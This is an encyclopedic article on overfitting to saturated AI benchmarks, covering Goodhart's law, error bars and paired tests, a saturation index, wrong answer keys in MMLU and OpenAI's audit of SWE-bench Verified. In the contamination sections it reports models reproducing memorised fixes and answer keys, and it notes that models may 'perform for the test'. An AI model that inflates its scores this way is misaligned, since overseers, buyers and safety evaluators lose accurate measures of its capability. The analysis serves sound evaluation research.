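# Overfitting to saturated AI benchmarks

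## Benchmarks, saturation and Goodhart's law

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions and scores a model by the percentage it answers correctly. Many benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum, and to each other, that their ranking means little. A developer can still try to raise its model's score by the last few points, but the gain may come only from fitting the model more closely to the test, rather than from making it more capable. This is called overfitting to a saturated benchmark.

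The basic method of benchmarking is older than language models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, describes it in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The organizers split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers use the training set however they like, and rank the models on the test set. A language model's training set is roughly the internet, so the organizers usually do not know which texts the model was trained on.

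The simplest benchmark score is the percentage of correct answers, but many current scores take more steps to calculate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes one composite index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The company runs each task three times, and automated tests mark every attempt as a pass or a fail. In another benchmark, a second language model grades answers about long documents against a checklist. In a third, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule while doing it. The final score therefore depends on the choice of grader, number of repeats, weights and harness (the software, prompts and tools through which the model runs).

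### Who relies on the scores

Developers usually cite benchmark results to argue that a new method works. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm largely depends on beating the best previous score. Benchmark results have also affected funding. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a poor showing on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the revival. Hardt notes that technology executives now cite their MMLU scores to shareholders.

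Buyers use benchmark scores to choose between models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 freely downloadable models on sorting users' requests by what the user wants. On SNIPS, a common test set with only seven categories, 32 of the 41 scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but did very poorly on the other test sets, so a buyer who looked only at SNIPS could have chosen it without seeing that weakness.

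Benchmark scores also inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release, and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, places that model above one danger threshold and below the next. The company judged that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict, partly because the new model's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons require tests that can still measure differences between models, and some no longer can. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model solved about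 100% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark when given thirty attempts at each. It quotes the company's conclusion on cyber tests: "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression." *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that AI oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

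These people care about a *target capability* rather than the test questions themselves. This is the real-world ability that the benchmark's makers set out to measure, such as doing mathematics or finding security holes. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for that ability. How well it does so depends on the benchmark's *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any benchmark can stand in for something as broad as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's story that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world but contains an odd and finite selection, with a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

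### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the top models. The top scores must be so close together that chance could account for the differences, and they must be approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. That maximum can be below 100%, for instance when the answer key contains mistakes.

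Akhtar and colleagues use the term *stagnation* when the top models tie but their scores are still far below the ceiling. Suppose five models all score between 31% and 32% on a set of hard physics problems. The benchmark does not separate them today, but a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, may spread the scores out again. Models can also tie where there is no ceiling. The United Nations University reports that in March 2026 the top models of six companies were within 25 Elo points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers. With a lead of 25 points, the higher-rated model is expected to win about 54% of the votes.

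A benchmark can still rank models after they have all passed human-level performance. If people average 85% on a large test and four models score 86%, 90%, 94% and 98%, the test still ranks the models well. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because good human baselines are often missing. Other authors use the word more loosely. The study with the 41 models calls a benchmark saturated once more than half of the models exceed 80%. That threshold doesn't show whether the benchmark still separates the best models.

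Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The true number under their own definition is probably somewhat lower, because their index treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark on which all the top models are stuck at low scores can therefore also count as highly saturated.

Benchmarks are being replaced quickly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it. A developer may have other reasons for leaving a benchmark out, such as cost or a weak result, so a missing score does not prove saturation. Harder tests have taken MMLU's place in such reports, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam.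 Artificial Analysis already lists both as "legacy" evaluations, though it keeps a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam in its index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that technical progress is outpacing many of the frameworks for evaluating it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

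Akhtar and colleagues call saturation a neutral phenomenon because top scores that converge near the ceiling may simply mean that the models have mastered the skill, provided the benchmark is a valid measure of a clearly defined one. Saturation is a problem when scores converge because the test is too small or too shallow to measure the remaining differences between models.

### Goodhart's law

The suspicion that the last points on a benchmark are worth less than the earlier ones is known as Goodhart's law, a term from economics. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Big data*, he has since called it "a throwaway line in a speech" and complained mildly that it is better known than his serious articles.

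Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but it depends on nobody trying to use it to control births. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples could still marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

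The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She gave an example close to saturation, observing that the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less that grade distinguishes them.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point about social statistics since about 1969. *Campbell's law* holds that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought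 school tests might be valuable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value once teachers aimed at the score instead.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the version of the law that best fits AI benchmarks. It describes a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. This can happen in four ways, from selection for lucky errors to deliberate gaming. A benchmark score may track capability closely across the whole range from weak to strong models, but it can still be misleading for models that developers built or picked to score well on it.

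Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though, and Strathern's wording of it is more absolute than the evidence warrants. Hardt points out that ImageNet reliably supported real improvements through nearly a decade of fierce competition.

### Three things called overfitting

People use the word "overfitting" for three different failures, and arguments about benchmarks often slide from one to another.

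In the standard form of overfitting, a model reproduces its training examples, including their quirks and errors, but does much worse on other examples. Test sets exist to detect this problem, which shows up as a large gap between training and test scores.

A developer can also overfit one particular test set. Suppose a team builds two hundred versions of a model and keeps whichever does best on the same 500 questions. The winner will lead partly because it happens to suit those questions. Leaked test questions in the training data inflate the score in a similar way. In both cases, the model scores higher on this test set than on new questions drawn in the same way, so only new questions can reveal the problem. Hardt writes that statisticians used to recommend locking the test set in a vault for this reason, whereas machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet.

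Developers can also fit a model to a test's format at the expense of the target capability. A developer might train a model on a hundred thousand word problems in the style of a maths benchmark, each tidily stated with a single whole number as its answer. The model may then do well on new problems in that style, so a fresh test set of the same kind would not reveal the weakness. It appears only on work that looks different, such as finding the mistake in a pupil's half-page of muddled reasoning. The score overstates how good the model is at mathematics, even though no test question has leaked and the score would replicate.

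### What three more points can consist of

Take an invented case. A school-maths benchmark has 500 questions. A company's old model scored 94% on it and the new one scores 97%, which is 485 correct answers instead of 470. The 15 extra answers could have come from any of these sources:

- Capability. The new model is better at school maths, and it would also do better on other questions and in a classroom.
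- Chance. With a different draw of 500 questions, a model at this level could easily land a point higher or lower. Many models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next.
- Faulty items. Suppose the answer key is wrong on ten questions. A model that solved every problem correctly would then score 98%, and a model with 99% must have matched at least five of the wrong answers. Some of the new model's gains could be of that kind.
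- Exposure. The questions or their solutions may have been in the training data, which is called contamination, or the developer may have trained the model on a great many questions of the same make.
- Choice of settings. The company may have tried several prompts, harnesses or versions of the model and published the best result, while the old model's 94% came from a single ordinary run.

These sources combine, and they can push the score in opposite directions. The new model's 97% could mean that it is four points better but lost a point to bad luck, or that it is no better at all.

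The problem is worse near the ceiling. The old model missed only 30 questions, so a dozen answers can account for much of any improvement. If the score had risen from 40% to 70%, a dozen answers gained through luck or leakage would have accounted for only 2.4 of the 30 points, and the conclusion that the model had improved would still have held. In a rise from 94% to 97%, the same dozen answers account for 2.4 of the 3 points.

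## When score differences fall within the measurement error

Chance is the easiest of these sources to measure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a very large pool of possible questions. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a model's score on those questions and the score it would get on the whole pool.

### The error in one score

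Suppose a model would answer a share s of the whole pool correctly. Each question then adds 1 to its total with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s. A right answer lies 1 − s above the average and a wrong answer lies s below it, so the average squared distance (the variance) is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and taking the square root brings it back to the units of the score:

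standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The true score s is unknown, so the formula uses the observed score instead. For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, this gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of observed scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, or 3.5 points either way in this case. The same model could easily have scored 77% or 83% on another 500 questions of the same kind.

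Measurement error is smaller when scores are near the ceiling. At 95% on 500 questions, the margin is 1.9 points either way. But the gaps between leading models have shrunk too, often to less than a point. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has only 198 items, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. First and third place were 0.75 points apart, or one and a half questions, and the margin on each score is about three points. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

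Measurement error also matters when two organisations test the same model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The developer reported 86.4%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time, so the gap is weak evidence that the developer overstated its score.

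The formula is unreliable for very small tests and for scores very close to 100%. A model that answers every question correctly gets a standard error of zero, even though it could still get another question wrong. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100% and has a width above zero even at a perfect score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 189 out of 198, the equivalent of the leading GPQA Diamond score, it runs from 91.6% to 97.6%.

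### The gap between two models

When two models answer separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two models near 95% on 500 questions each, this is 1.4 points, so the gap must be about 2.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

In the invented school-maths case, the score rose from 94% to 97% on 500 questions. This three-point gain is just above the 2.6-point threshold. Luck with the questions could still account for a good part of it, though probably not all of it.

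R&D World (2026) lists scores for four Anthropic models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, Fable 5 95.0%, Mythos Preview 93.9% and Opus 4.8 88.6%. By this calculation, Mythos 5 is clearly ahead of Opus 4.8, but its lead over Mythos Preview is only 1.1 standard errors.

How large would a test have to be to detect a one-point gap, say between 95% and 96%? It isn't enough for the true gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, because the observed gap would then fall short of the threshold half the time. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detection, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. The number of questions is then

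n = 2.8² × (s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B)) / gap²

Detecting the difference between scores of 95% and 96% takes about 6,700 questions for each model. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a half-point difference would take about four times as many.

### Asking both models the same questions

Both models usually answer the same questions, and the same ones tend to be hard for both. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by counting only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, which may be few. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve got the same 143 questions right and the same 5 wrong, so those 148 questions could not separate any two models.

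Suppose model A gets 475 of 500 questions right and model B gets 485. If there are 14 questions that only one of them gets right, B must have got 12 of those and A two. If the models were equally good, each of those 14 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. But the same scores are compatible with 30 such questions split 20 to 10, and chance produces a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Distinguishing these cases requires a paired test, which uses the question-by-question results. Such a test can reliably rank two models even when the error bars on their separate scores overlap. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which compares models on working out what an ambiguous word means, uses paired tests for close contests and treats the top systems on its leaderboard as tied.

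In the coin-toss version, when each model answers each question once, only a lead of at least six questions can pass. If the models disagree on five questions and B wins all five, the probability of a split this uneven is 1 in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With six out of six, it falls to 1 in 32, or about 3%. A six-question lead is 1.2 points on a 500-item benchmark and 3 points on GPQA Diamond.

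In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) show that the smallest detectable gap depends on both the size of the test and how often the models agree. If the test has n questions and the models disagree on a share d of them, the smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection is about 2.8 × √(d/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to techniques for answering questions about long videos. One technique's 3.0-point gain was better evidence of a real improvement than another's 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the versions with and without the first technique disagreed less often.

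In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the paired error for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired gap is usually about the same as that of a single score. This makes the variance of the paired gap about half that of the unpaired gap. For a one-point gap near 95%, pairing therefore reduces the number of questions needed from 6,700 to about 3,400. Comparing two very similar models, such as successive versions from one developer, may take fewer. If they disagree on only 2% of questions, about 1,600 are enough.

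The table gives the resulting limits for two models whose scores average 95%. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb.

| Number of questions | 95% margin on one score | Detectable gap, separate questions | Detectable gap, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | ±3.0 points | 6.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±1.9 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 2,500 (Humanity's Last Exam) | ±0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
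| 14,042 (MMLU) | ±0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Researchers were already reporting gains too small to detect reliably before the current generation of models. Card and colleagues examined GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. On SST-2, one of its tests, the best model scored 97.2% on 1,821 items. They estimated that a new model would have to score 1.02 points higher for researchers to detect the improvement reliably, but papers that claimed a record on SST-2 reported an average gain of only 0.57 points. They add that when a test is too small, gains that reach statistical significance tend to be exaggerated, because a small improvement can reach significance only when chance inflates the measured gain.

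### Repeated runs and related questions

When each model answers each question once, the standard error already includes the run-to-run variation in its answers. Averaging several runs reduces that variation but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that run-to-run variation is usually the larger source of error in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50% need a gap of 11 points to pass the 95% test if the comparison is unpaired and each model answers each question once. Pairing lowers the required gap to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging works only if the developer includes all the runs instead of picking the best one.

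Repeated runs cannot replace the standard error, because they measure only how much a score varies on the same questions, not how much it would vary on new ones. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, for including only run-to-run variation.

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model on DROP tripled, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and the test is about as precise as one with 700 independent questions.

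Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much information different benchmarks lose when their problems are alike. GSM-Symbolic generates school-maths problems by changing the names and numbers in a template. From the correlation between problems that share a template, Qiu estimated that 100 problems from 10 templates are worth about 13 independent ones. The SWE-bench Verified tasks were much less alike, and 40 tasks from two software projects were worth about 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

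### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues' measure of saturation compares the spread in scores among the five best models with the measurement error in the difference between two scores. For example, if the best model scores 93% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, the spread is three percentage points.

1. The spread between first and fifth place is 3 points.
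2. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions n with an *effective test size* of n^0.5, its square root. Here 10,000 questions count as 100.
3. The standard error of the gap at that size is √((0.93 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.10)/100), or 3.9 points.
4. Dividing the spread by the error gives a ratio R of 0.76.
5. The index is exp(−R²), which comes to 0.56.

An index of 1 means the top five models have identical scores, and the index falls towards 0 as the spread grows relative to the error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five spanned 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22.

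With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error in the example is 0.39 points, R is 7.6 and the index is practically zero. The second step raises the index to 0.56, in the middle of the scale, even though the best model answered 300 more questions correctly than the fifth-best, which is a statistically significant difference by any ordinary test.

Reducing n somewhat is reasonable, since related questions carry less information than independent ones. But for most of the benchmarks above, taking the square root reduces n much more than the measured corrections do. It would leave DROP with 98 effective questions and MGSM with 50, while Miller's figures imply about 1,000 and about 700. The two methods give similar results only for the set of 100 problems from 10 templates, where the square root is 10 and the measured effective size is about 13.

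### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for their 60 benchmarks from the top five scores on public leaderboards. They also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, languages and answer format, to see which are associated with saturation. The 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation have an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of them reached 0.9, the threshold for "very high".

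An ordinary significance test can tell apart the leaders on some of those 29 benchmarks. An index of 0.7 corresponds to an R of 0.6 at the reduced size. That is a spread of 2.8 true standard errors on a benchmark with 500 independent questions, and 6 on one with 10,000. The cut-off roughly agrees with the usual 95% threshold only for benchmarks of about 100 questions.

The saturation categories depend heavily on using the square root of the test size. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test size in a robustness check, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category.

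The other 49 benchmarks may also be saturated, because the index is too lenient at full size. If five models are equally good and their errors are independent, first and fifth place will typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart by luck alone, which gives an index of about 0.07. MATH-500's index drops from 0.92 to 0.14 at full size, even though its first and fifth models are only five problems apart, a gap that the unpaired test cannot distinguish from chance. The headline that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore best read as a rough estimate, and probably a high one. A firmer count would need an effective size for each benchmark and the models' answers to each question, so that the comparisons could be paired.

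The study's explanations for saturation need similar care. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated by the 0.7 criterion, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. When Akhtar and colleagues fitted all the properties together, age and test size were the two most consistent predictors. That supports the idea that benchmarks become saturated with use, but older benchmarks also differ in other ways and may, for example, have been easier from the start.

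Larger tests had lower saturation, as one would expect if precision matters, but at least some of the correlation comes from the index's formula. The formula includes the number of questions, so if two benchmarks have the same top scores, the larger one automatically gets the lower index.

Several other factors made little difference to saturation. Benchmarks with many citations were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for age. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between multiple-choice and free-form tests, or between public and private ones. English-only benchmarks appeared more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.

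Akhtar and colleagues' data have some flaws, but these don't always change how a benchmark is classified. For example, the data list GPQA Diamond with 564 questions instead of 198. Correcting the count raises its saturation index from about 0.80 to 0.88, and it counts as highly saturated either way.

### Other ways of counting

The number of benchmarks that count as saturated also depends on which models are compared. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the best model with the median one, and excluded only four benchmarks for having a gap below 0.05 on a normalised scale. A benchmark can pass this check even if its top five models are tied. It may still be useful for choosing between a strong model and a mediocre one, but not for deciding which company is ahead.

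*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examines progress over time on 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks with a longer history, a clustering algorithm sorted 1,079 curves of the best score so far into three groups. The best score kept rising in 460 curves, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed flat for a long time before a late jump in 241.

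Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation, but they did not test whether the top models were statistically tied. The best score on a benchmark can level off because it has reached the benchmark's ceiling, because methods have stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest. The late jumps show that a flat curve can be temporary. A year later, Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reported minimal progress on most of the benchmarks in that year's AI Index. The best ImageNet score rose by only 0.1 points in 2022, from 91% in 2021. These older figures can't be compared with the 29 out of 60 to tell whether saturation is becoming more common, because they count flat curves rather than tied models.

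## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests among the last unsolved items

A benchmark score's standard error reflects chance in which questions were selected, but not mistakes in the grading. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, adding more questions of the same quality leaves 5% wrong. These errors make little difference to a weak model's score, but they can account for most of the questions a strong model still fails.

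### Why faulty items pile up near the ceiling

Suppose the grader rejects correct answers on a share f of a benchmark's items. A model solves a share a of the sound items. It also gets credit for a share g of the faulty ones, either by luck or because it has seen the expected answer. Then

score = (1 − f)a + fg

A perfect model has a = 1, so it scores 1 − f(1 − g). If 5% of the items are faulty and it gets no credit for them, it scores 95%. A weaker model that solves 98% of the sound items can beat it if it has memorised the expected answers to the faulty ones, because it then scores 98.1%.

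Faulty items make up the following share of a model's failures:

f(1 − g) / (f(1 − g) + (1 − f)(1 − a))

With f = 5% and g = 0 again, a model that solves half of the sound items has about 10% of its failures on faulty ones. That share is 34% for a model that solves 90% of the sound items and 84% for one that solves 99%. It rises because the number of faulty items stays the same while better models fail fewer sound ones.

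Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified for those whose automated tests require details that the task description doesn't specify, so that a correct solution can fail. Two language models acting as judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

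### Wrong keys in MMLU

The simplest fault is a wrong letter in the answer key of a multiple-choice test. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions, or about 900, are faulty.

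The experts first judged whether each question and its options were clear, and then whether exactly one option was right and matched the key. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions and a wrong key in about a third. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original source, and part of the question ended up as option A while the real option D was missing. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include.

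A model that knew every subject perfectly would score about 93.5% on MMLU if it missed every faulty question. It could probably score somewhat higher, because a good reader can often guess the intended answer to an unclear question. But when the answer key is wrong, the model can get the point only by giving a wrong answer.

The faults lowered scores a great deal in the worst-affected subjects. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank, such as Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th to first. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because 16th place was among more than 50 models and first place was among ten. On the 43 sound questions, the best and worst of the ten were three questions apart, and four models tied for first.

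In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the answer key. This is plausible for questions with wrong keys, but many of the law questions are faulty only because they omit that American law applies, which a model can guess without having seen the question before.

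### How SWE-bench Verified grades a solution

Programming benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss bugs. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it edits the code.

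The harness then runs two sets of tests, neither of which the model sees. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the model has not broken anything else. A solution counts only if it passes both sets.

The developers wrote the fail-to-pass tests in the same change as their own fix, to confirm that it worked, so a different but equally correct fix may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The tests required a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion, so a model that saw only the bug report had almost no chance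 of passing.

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge how far its models could act on their own, and faulty tasks made the models look weaker than they were. It worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if even one reported a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of those that remained became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

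### OpenAI's audit of 138 hard tasks

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

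They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too *narrow* and accepted only one way of writing the solution. In another 26, the tests were too *wide* and checked for functions that the description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. A user opened an issue requesting that pylint's diagrams show the types declared in the code. The developers' fix added a helper function called "get_annotation", which the tests load by name but the issue doesn't mention. If a model writes a working solution without a function of that name, the tests will stop with an error before they check anything.

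A task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has tests that cover more than the task description. The developers had fixed three separate issues with one function in a single change, and the tests check all three. The description mentions only one, a missing solution to a certain type of equation. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, and Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that faults are much rarer among tasks that most systems solve.

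Some tasks also fail for technical reasons, for example because a test needs internet access that the harness blocks. Epoch AI omits 16 tasks, listed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, because they do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI calculates that its omissions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller.

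### Fixes that models could recall

OpenAI's second reason for giving up on the benchmark was that its tasks come from popular public projects, so a model may have seen the fixes in its training data. OpenAI tested this on three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 was given the description, the developers' fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to question the model under test and elicit details it could know only from training. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model revealed. Where the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself.

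All three models reproduced at least some fixes. OpenAI's model received a task number and a fragment of an issue about logins with no username, and it produced the correct change, including a check for a missing password that the fragment did not mention. Anthropic's model quoted word for word a comment that the developers had deleted from the code. Google's model received only a task number and gave the exact new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

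These examples show that each developer's model had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to its score, since OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected. The questioner also pressed each model for the fix, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed might still have solved the task without remembering the fix.

The strongest evidence that exposure affected scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from the web framework Django, require a new setting with the exact name "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a setting with this name may have been added around Django 4.1, and then implemented it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, although earlier models may also have solved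 some of them.

Faulty tests and contamination therefore reinforce each other. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a model that passes such a task must have guessed the missing detail, worked it out from the surrounding code or recalled it from training. It need not have seen the benchmark to recall the detail, since ordinary training on later versions of pylint would include the function "get_annotation", and Django's public release notes mention "edit_only". This knowledge saves a good programmer some work on a sound task, but it can decide whether a model passes a task with missing requirements. If two models are equally good at programming and have already solved the sound tasks, the one with more exposure to such code and documentation will score higher.

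Prathifkumar et al. (2025) describe an experiment in which o3 had to use only the text of an issue to name the file containing the bug, without seeing the code or a list of files. It was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench. Some of that success could come from general familiarity with these projects rather than memory of the fixes.

Anthropic, however, screened its Claude Mythos Preview model for memorised solutions and concluded that memorisation did not explain the model's gains. According to a summary page titled *SWE-bench*, a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution was memorised, based on signs such as copied code and distinctive comments. This method should catch a fix reproduced from memory, but it may miss a solution that the model wrote itself except for one remembered name.

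### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are longer and include written requirements meant to supply what the original issue leaves out. When OpenAI ran its recall test on these tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

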